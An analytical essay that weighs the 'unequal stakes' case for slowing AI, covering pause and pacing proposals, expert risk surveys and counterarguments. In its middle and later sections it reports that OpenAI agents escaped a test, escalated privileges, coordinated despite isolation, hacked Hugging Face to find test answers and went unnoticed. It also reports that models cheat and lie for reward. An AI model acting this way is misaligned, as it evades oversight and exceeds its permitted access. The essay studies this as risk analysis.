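# Arguing for an AI slowdown from unequal stakes: is needless delay a smaller mistake than catastrophe?

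## The argument and the slowdowns it is used to support

The asymmetric-stakes argument supports slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents say society could make two mistakes. It could slow AI down when continuing would have been safe, and lose some time and the benefits better AI would have brought in that time. Or it could continue when it should have slowed down, and lose everything. They consider the first mistake far smaller, so they conclude that anyone who cannot tell which situation we are in should prefer to slow down.

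People can follow the argument without settling the technical dispute over AI risk, so it appeals to those who cannot judge that dispute. "Losing everything" means a catastrophe caused by AI, either human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most people who fear this expect it to come from superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A few "frontier" companies, which train the most capable models, are working towards superintelligence. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They have not solved alignment, the problem of making a model reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which AI gains capabilities. A pause is the strongest kind of slowdown short of a ban. Developers stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met, while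 existing models stay in use.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) argued bluntly in November that "the stakes of overregulation are minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating here". She was disagreeing with people around her who worry a great deal about getting AI rules exactly right. She thinks bad rules will very often just slow AI by accident, so they are small mistakes too.

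### The table and its premises

The argument fits in a table with two choices and two ways the world might be.

| | Full pace would have been safe | Full pace would have ended in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | Needless delay: the benefits of better AI arrive later | No catastrophe, provided the slowdown works |
| **Go on** | The benefits arrive on time | Missed warning: a catastrophe that slowing would have prevented |

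The two mistakes are needless delay and missed warning. The proviso in the top right cell matters a lot because if AI is dangerous and slowing down would not help, catastrophe comes whether or not we slow down, and a slowdown at most delays it.

Nothing follows from the four cells alone. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court to stop it on the ground that it might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They could have drawn the same table, with a few years of delayed physics in one corner and the planet in the other. Physicists switched the machine on anyway, and they were right to, because they had good reasons to put the probability at practically nil. To tell the AI case from the collider case we need the premises that the table leaves out:

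1. Catastrophe is likely enough to matter if AI development goes on at its present pace.
2. A slowdown would make catastrophe less likely.
3. Governments and companies can actually carry the slowdown out.
4. Delay costs much less than catastrophe, and people can undo it.
5. Therefore AI development should slow down.

What counts as "likely enough" depends on the rest of the list, because a small probability of catastrophe can justify an effective measure with few downsides, while even a large one cannot justify a measure that does nothing. Grace's sentence compares only the sizes of the two losses. Using it to recommend a slowdown also requires an estimate of how much that slowdown would change the odds of catastrophe.

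Someone who has always taken the danger of AI seriously can still change his mind about slowing down, purely because he has changed his mind about what the extra time would achieve. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could barely act in the world, and they were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He writes that studying alignment on them felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his judgement, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment.

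The argument assumes that a slowdown can be carried out, which has to be true of rivals as well as willing developers. If the careful companies slow down and a careless one does not, the careless one takes the lead. The table therefore needs a third row for a slowdown that only some developers join, which could be worse than no slowdown.

The premise about delay contains two claims, that delay does little harm and that people can reverse it. Grace defends the second, arguing that if we stopped AI development, the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time would be low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. The analogy is a bit too convenient, because someone on fire knows he is in danger, while the asymmetric-stakes argument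 is meant for people who don't know whether AI will lead to catastrophe. But her point about restarting doesn't depend on the analogy.

People could reverse the policy but not recover the lost time. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. Anyone who dies during a needless delay, before an advance that would otherwise have come in time to help them, is in the same position. These deaths may still be a tiny loss next to extinction, but describing the loss as "we lose some time" leaves them out.

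A more cautious version of the argument does not treat the harm from delay as minuscule. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US policy think tank, write that slowing AI should not be taken lightly, given what AI might do for medicine and the supply of labour. They recommend "low-regret" steps, which would prepare for a slowdown and do little harm if the risks prove overblown. This keeps the reasoning about unequal mistakes but applies it only where the harm from a false alarm is small. It is easier to defend than Grace's version, but it supports much more limited measures.

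### Why the argument returned in 2026

The main reason is the pace of AI progress. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI itself is doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. If it goes far enough, people will have less time to notice a problem and react with each generation of models, which makes waiting for clearer evidence riskier than it used to be.

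In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could attack software. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, gave themselves higher privileges and reached a machine with internet access. They then hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools, after inferring that it might hold the solutions to the test. The journalist Jesse Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* adds two details that alarmed people more than the break-in did. The agents communicated and coordinated in ways OpenAI had not anticipated, though the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

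The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is an extrapolation, and even that outcome would be far short of extinction. But the incident does show that a leading company lost control of its models during a test without knowing it.

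A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,300 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world pace this work deliberately.

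People have often misread this request. In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development, when they had asked for the ability to slow it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signers want mechanisms ready for later, and that someone can sign without thinking the time to use them has come. Some signers do not think it has. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that to survive, "we must coordinate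 to slow down the race." OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake. Coxon said that researchers who clearly see the hazards keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

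Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But Hubinger stayed in his job, so two people who know the work from inside and agree that the danger is real made opposite choices. This suggests that establishing the danger may not be enough to win the case for a slowdown.

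### What people want slowed

The term "slowing AI" covers very different proposals. The five below differ in what they restrict, who would have to act, how long the restriction would last and what would end it.

| Proposal | What would slow or stop | Who would have to act | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, with governments stepping in if they refused | At least six months | The calendar, with shared safety rules written in the meantime |
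| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | The rate of capability gains; training goes on | Anthropic alone, then companies in democracies, then governments worldwide | No fixed term; he speaks of gaining a year or two | Developers make each model safe enough and outside evaluators confirm it |
| Amodei's outline of a law, November 2026 | Use of a much more capable model to build its successors; models whose capabilities outrun their safety | Frontier companies, under US law | 60 to 90 days at first for the wait | The wait runs out, or safety catches up |
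| Ban on recursive self-improvement | AI building its own successors without people | Governments, in every country with a frontier company if the ban is to hold | Open-ended | Repeal, or a condition that legislators write in |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026) | Superintelligence; for a while, all advanced AI development | US Congress | Permanent for the ban, temporary for the pause | Repeal for the ban, comprehensive federal rules for the pause |

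The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers named a model and a minimum number of months, which made it unusually clear what would have counted as compliance. No leading company adopted the pause.

Pacing is deliberately vaguer. It means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work keeps up, without halting training. Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and six researchers from the evaluation group METR have had such access to new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei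 modelli e chiede una legge*. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Last, democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. To keep China from gaining from any of this, Amodei would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and protect models better against theft and unauthorised copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

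Amodei would begin with evaluators because they can check whether a promise to slow down is being kept. The slowdown itself has to come from the agreements that follow this first step.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific. It outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the last two. Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the pacing rule, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without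 matching improvements in safety. An agency would set these thresholds, which are the most important numbers in the proposal, and Amodei gives no values for them. The law would hardly slow anyone if the thresholds were high, but it could work much like a pause if they were low.

Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

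A ban on recursive self-improvement would go further. The columnist Ezra Klein called for one in the *New York Times* on 20 September, and the economist Tyler Cowen took up the question two days later, as Liron Shapira notes in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. Such a ban is hard to define. Amodei separates AI that assists human developers, which companies already use a great deal, from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human taking part. A company could comply with a ban on only full recursive self-improvement by keeping one engineer nominally in charge. Banning all AI assistance would take away an everyday tool, and inspectors would have to check how thousands of programmers write their code.

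The most sweeping proposal in the table comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The asymmetric-stakes argument applies differently to the permanent ban than to the pause, which Congress can end by putting those regulations in place.

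### What each mistake would cost

The harm done by a needless pause depends partly on what people would keep. They would still have existing models, which already do a lot. Singal writes that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code themselves. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment on the employees' letter, credits current AI with superhuman feats of software engineering, breakthroughs in mathematics and faster scientific research. None of that would stop, and businesses and laboratories would probably keep finding uses for the models they had for years. Safety researchers could also keep studying current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

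So the benefit lost to a needless pause is the difference between what existing models would achieve in that time and what their successors would have achieved. That difference could be large. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and if today's models are not good enough for that, patients would wait longer for those cures. But the loss is smaller than that of doing without AI, which people sometimes picture when they hear "pause".

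A pause would also do nothing directly about the dangers of existing models, though it would give defenders time to prepare. These models can find and exploit flaws in real software, as Hugging Face learned. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, points out that AI can already design viruses not found in nature.

If AI was safe all along, Amodei's waiting period would have delayed one use of each much more capable model by two or three months, while the company remained free to sell the same model to customers. A narrow ban on recursive self-improvement would have given up whatever extra speed comes from taking people out of the process, but research led by humans would have continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have ruled out everything superintelligence could have done for as long as the ban stood, so it is a delay only if somebody eventually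 lifts it. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Grace's claim about restarting when it is used to support a permanent ban, but hardly at all when it is used to support a 90-day wait.

If AI was dangerous, the ranking roughly reverses. A ban on superintelligence that held everywhere would remove the main source of the danger. A wait of 60 to 90 days helps only with problems that people can find and fix in that time. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI thinks it far too short, and told reporters that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from dramatically accelerating. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies where AI is heading, raise a deeper objection, also reported by Common Dreams. They argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models one at a time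 could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If that is right, pacing might lower the risk very little, and false reassurance could even raise it. Amodei's plan depends on evaluators being able to tell when a model is safe enough, and I find no easy answer to this objection in it.

A speaker can therefore mislead an audience without saying anything false. If he describes the cost of a 90-day wait and the benefit of a worldwide ban, his audience comes away supporting a policy with that cost and that benefit, which nobody has proposed. Opponents make the reverse mistake when they answer a proposal for a short wait by citing the cost of giving up advanced AI permanently.

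Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns whether a pause would hold. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he would like Amodei to separate these reasons and say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, the remaining disagreement would be about enforcement. Mowshowitz presumes he would say no, in which case the disagreement would be about how dangerous AI is and how much would be lost by pausing.

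## How likely catastrophe is when experts disagree

Anyone who makes the asymmetric-stakes argument needs some idea of how likely catastrophe is, and most people would ask experts. The writer Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that an outsider can usually trust experts who agree, but AI researchers do not agree. In a survey from December 2024, a quarter of them put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. A layperson's estimate would therefore depend heavily on which researcher they asked.

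Some of the disagreement among experts is only apparent, because they were answering different survey questions. So it helps to look at what each survey covered before comparing the answers.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs LEAP, a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth round, which covered catastrophes. In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast such disasters. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains the dashboard, and the economist Tim Harford gives some of the models' answers in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

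AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents.

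Two other expert surveys made the news in 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how MIT researchers asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds, and let them see one another's reasoning between rounds. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts.

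| Who answered | What counted as catastrophe | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Nordic experts, November 2026 | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | 60–80% from three mathematicians; others call the risk low or decline to estimate |
| AI models, September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2030; 2050 | Under 0.5%; under 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI directly causes the deaths of over 10% of the world's population | 2030; 2050 | 0.3%; 2% |
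| MIT panel, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | None | Median 10%, mean 18% |

The MIT and LEAP results are compatible because they define catastrophe differently. A single very bad cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage, which would count as a catastrophe for the MIT panel but fall hundreds of millions of deaths short of LEAP's definition. The MIT figure is therefore the wrong one to quote in an argument about extinction.

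The gap between LEAP and AI Impacts is harder to attribute to differences in their questions. AI Impacts set no deadline in its main question and, unlike LEAP, counted a future in which AI takes power but leaves most people alive. Both differences push the AI Impacts figure up. But its respondents gave 2042 as the median date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so much of what they fear should happen by 2050 or soon after. The two groups probably also think differently. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while AI Impacts contacted only people who publish technical research.

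The argument's first premise is about what happens if AI development continues at its present pace. None of the figures in the table quite measures this, because the respondents were predicting what will happen, including anything governments do to prevent catastrophe. A reader commenting on Hanania's article noticed this and suggested that some optimistic forecasters assume governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If so, their optimism is not a reason against curbing it.

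Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and is a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He gave this estimate in his November lectures, which the podcast 80,000 Hours republished as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects us to do better, though he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high under realistic policies. His estimate is for takeover, which some people might survive.

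AI forecasters may eventually help with such questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But he lists conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") among the remaining challenges. He also says we still need to learn how quickly accuracy falls as questions become less ordinary, which matters here because questions about human extinction are far from ordinary.

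### Earlier attempts, and why the two sides stayed apart

AI Impacts asked the same main question in its October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). So the median doubled in 14 months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer with round numbers like 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when fairly few of them change their minds.

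In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers a narrower question, about catastrophe caused specifically by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the figure for catastrophe from AI in general. The narrower event can't be more likely, since it is one of the ways the broader one could happen. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the numbers are clearly too imprecise to rely on heavily. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

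In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity, argued about them in teams for months, and earned rewards for persuading one another. Their estimates of AI risk hardly converged. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. For an AI disaster killing more than 10% of humanity, their estimates were about 2% and 12%.

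The institute then had 22 people with strongly opposed views work together for eight weeks. In results published in 2024, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about the longer run and about how the world works in general. They differed little about what AI would be able to do by 2030, and the institute found little sign that they had misunderstood each other. The sceptics thought that a claim as extraordinary as extinction needs very strong evidence, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned participants thought that building something more capable than humans is dangerous unless somebody shows otherwise. The sceptics put the chance of severe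 harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a major fall in population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, so a large part of their dispute was about timing.

Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved before 2030 and might bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to wait until the experts agree.

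### Turning many estimates into one

A layperson who cannot tell which experts are right could combine their estimates. Suppose half put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 20%, roughly the gap between the institute's two groups. The ordinary average is (0.1 + 20) / 2, or about 10%.

Many forecasters prefer to average odds, using the geometric mean. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.1% corresponds to 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, which here is √(0.25 × 0.001) ≈ 0.016. These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.6%.

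So the same experts' estimates average to either 10% or 1.6%, depending on which type of average is used, and most listeners would never hear which one it was. A slowdown that is worth having only when the risk exceeds 5% would be justified under the first average but not the second.

The ordinary average makes sense if you think that one of the two camps is right and have no idea which. There is then an even chance that the risk is 20% or 0.1%, so your own probability should be about 10%. The ordinary average also limits the influence of anyone who is wildly overconfident that nothing will go wrong, whereas a few such people could practically decide the geometric mean of the odds. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the ordinary average would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.6% to 0.05%.

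The geometric mean, on the other hand, is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Someone who says 0.1% is making a much stronger claim than someone who says 1%, and might have good evidence for it, but the difference barely changes the ordinary average. Averaging the odds this way has also done well on everyday forecasting questions, where people mostly share the same information but make different errors in judging it.

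The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose an incident occurs that everyone agrees is four times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Each expert should multiply their odds by four. The sceptics go to 0.4% and the concerned experts to 50%. The geometric mean of these odds gives 6%, the same as updating the original 1.6%. With the ordinary average, the order matters. Updating the original 10% gives 31%, but averaging the updated estimates gives 25%. The results differ because the concerned experts were less surprised by the incident, so they should count for more than half afterwards, while a fixed average keeps the weights equal.

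The method used to combine forecasts matters little when forecasters roughly agree. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group that pools its members' views by geometric mean, had estimates of 10%, 10%, 40% and 12% for a third world war. It reported 15%, while the ordinary average would have been 18%. The choice of method becomes important only when forecasters are far apart, as they are on AI.

For AI catastrophe, the ordinary average seems the better choice, because the 2024 study suggests that the two groups have different worldviews and did not simply misread the same evidence in different ways. But the ordinary average depends heavily on how many people from each camp a survey reaches. If only a tenth of the experts said 20% and the rest said 0.1%, the average would fall from 10% to about 2%. There is no neutral way to set the ratio of economists to machine-learning researchers. Tom Adamczewski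 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that turning the AI Impacts data on dates into a single curve also requires several judgement calls.

### Reasons to think the risk is low

Looking at experts' reasons is more useful than counting how many are on each side. In a 2026 open letter to Scott Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker gave four arguments against fearing superintelligence. The first is that people who expect doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to something all-knowing. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

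Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in every ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will presumably be more intelligent than GPT-6. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering. He also compares Pinker's argument to a joke paper that claims to prove machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

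I think most readers would agree that Alexander wins on the first half of Pinker's argument, since models have kept improving at nearly everything at once. The half about experiments is stronger. A superintelligence could not deduce all of biology by reasoning alone, and this might slow it down a lot. But it would not need all of biology to gain an advantage over humanity. Christiano's list of the advantages AI might have includes hacking and persuasion, and an AI could practise both without a laboratory.

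Another doubt is whether a very capable AI would want anything harmful. Katja Grace, who argues for slowing AI and has led all four AI Impacts surveys, raised this herself in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She noted that an AI can be useful at making appointments without trying to maximise anything. Employers usually want staff who stick to their role, so developers may have commercial reasons to avoid building AI that pursues its goals whatever the consequences. Today's systems also learn from examples, which lets them pick up subtleties that nobody could write down. A program that learned to draw faces this way doesn't leave out the nose, so perhaps one that learns human values won't leave out anything vital either.

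These are good points, but some have held up better than others. Modern models do understand what people want remarkably well. Christiano worries that developers reward them for high scores, and that the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this description. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was graded and outwit it. They did not need to hate humans to do this. Christiano says that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over.

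Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a "normal technology". They think inventions change the world only as fast as people and organisations adopt them, and adopting electricity took decades. Similarly slow adoption of AI would leave time to find problems and fix them with familiar tools such as testing, liability and security.

The normal-technology view is probably right about many of AI's economic effects, but some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. OpenAI had not even released one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside AI companies and would not require hospitals or law firms to buy anything. The normal-technology view can account for these cases only if a very capable AI could not do much harm from inside a company before the rest of the world noticed and responded. OpenAI's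 failure to notice that break-in gives some reason to doubt this.

Some economists doubt that self-improvement would speed up AI progress much, because research tends to give diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. If AI research follows this pattern, each improvement will be harder to find than the last, even when AI does the research.

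The reply is that the number of researchers would grow too. If every doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the one before, the next doubling still arrives sooner when each one makes AI more than twice as productive at research. If each makes AI less than twice as productive, progress slows down. So diminishing returns alone don't determine whether progress would accelerate, and nobody has measured the balance well enough to say how long an acceleration would last. Amodei's observation that AI has advanced much faster since the summer suggests that productivity gains outweigh the extra research needed for now. If the economists turn out to be right, there would be more time before superintelligence arrives, but the delay wouldn't make it safe.

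### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection, which doesn't depend on any of the arguments above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), they argue that forecasts of extinction from AI give vague fears "a facade of quantification". They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would care about the number until they produced evidence. Insurers can predict car crashes from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from physics, but forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory.

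They think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to explain why, and that "an expert said 10%" is not an adequate explanation. They don't oppose forecasting itself, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

This is largely correct, and people who use the asymmetric-stakes argument should accept it. Harford makes a similar point about testing forecasters. The usual test is to set a deadline and wait, which he calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everybody will die. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, saying that 10% is "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

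But the objection applies equally to low estimates, since the sceptics who said 0.12% had no record of similar events either. A government that carries on as before because the probability is unreliable is acting as though it were low, and it has no better reason to believe that than to believe it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments should leave people alone unless they have good grounds to interfere. That is a respectable political principle about who bears the burden of proof, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

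### Who the experts are, and how well they have predicted

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and perhaps more likely to answer a survey about them. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median probability was about 50% before the event began, ten times the median in the 2023 survey.

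The bias can also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers may go into AI because they are optimistic about it. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts probably reached too few people from the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. Because nine out of ten researchers did not reply, nobody can say in which direction the result is off, or by how much.

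Estimates from employees of those companies are hard to interpret because their financial interests could bias them in either direction. Sceptics often say that talk of extinction is advertising because it makes the product seem impressive, but the employees also own shares that strict regulation might make less valuable. SMARTmania describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with 12 current and former employees, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

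People's incentives are a reason to check what they say, but are rarely enough to establish whether it's true. One partial check is whether someone holds a view even when doing so is against his own interests. Coxon gave up a career at Anthropic over his view, which makes it hard to believe that he was advertising, though he may be sincere and mistaken.

The forecasters' record is another check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve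 something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in about 2054, but it solved one in September 2026.

Given Todd's scores, it is fair to infer that some of the superforecasters' estimates of the danger are also too low. Anyone who gave a low risk by 2030 or 2050 because they thought powerful AI was decades away should now raise that estimate. But the scores are no evidence against someone who expects AI to progress quickly and still thinks it will be easy to control.

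Forecasts of AI's consequences also have quite a different record from forecasts of its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Hinton predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within five years. According to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), he now says this was far too early, partly because cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them and partly because he had misunderstood what radiologists do. He was right that computers would learn to read scans. Predicting a catastrophe requires predicting both what AI will be able to do and what will happen as a result, and the experts have shown much less skill at the second.

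### Acting before the experts agree

Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing AI models. In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50% and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He uses this rough figure to convey that several of the most basic debates about AI remain open. He does not expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he thinks we have to act without the answers, and he wants a pause now.

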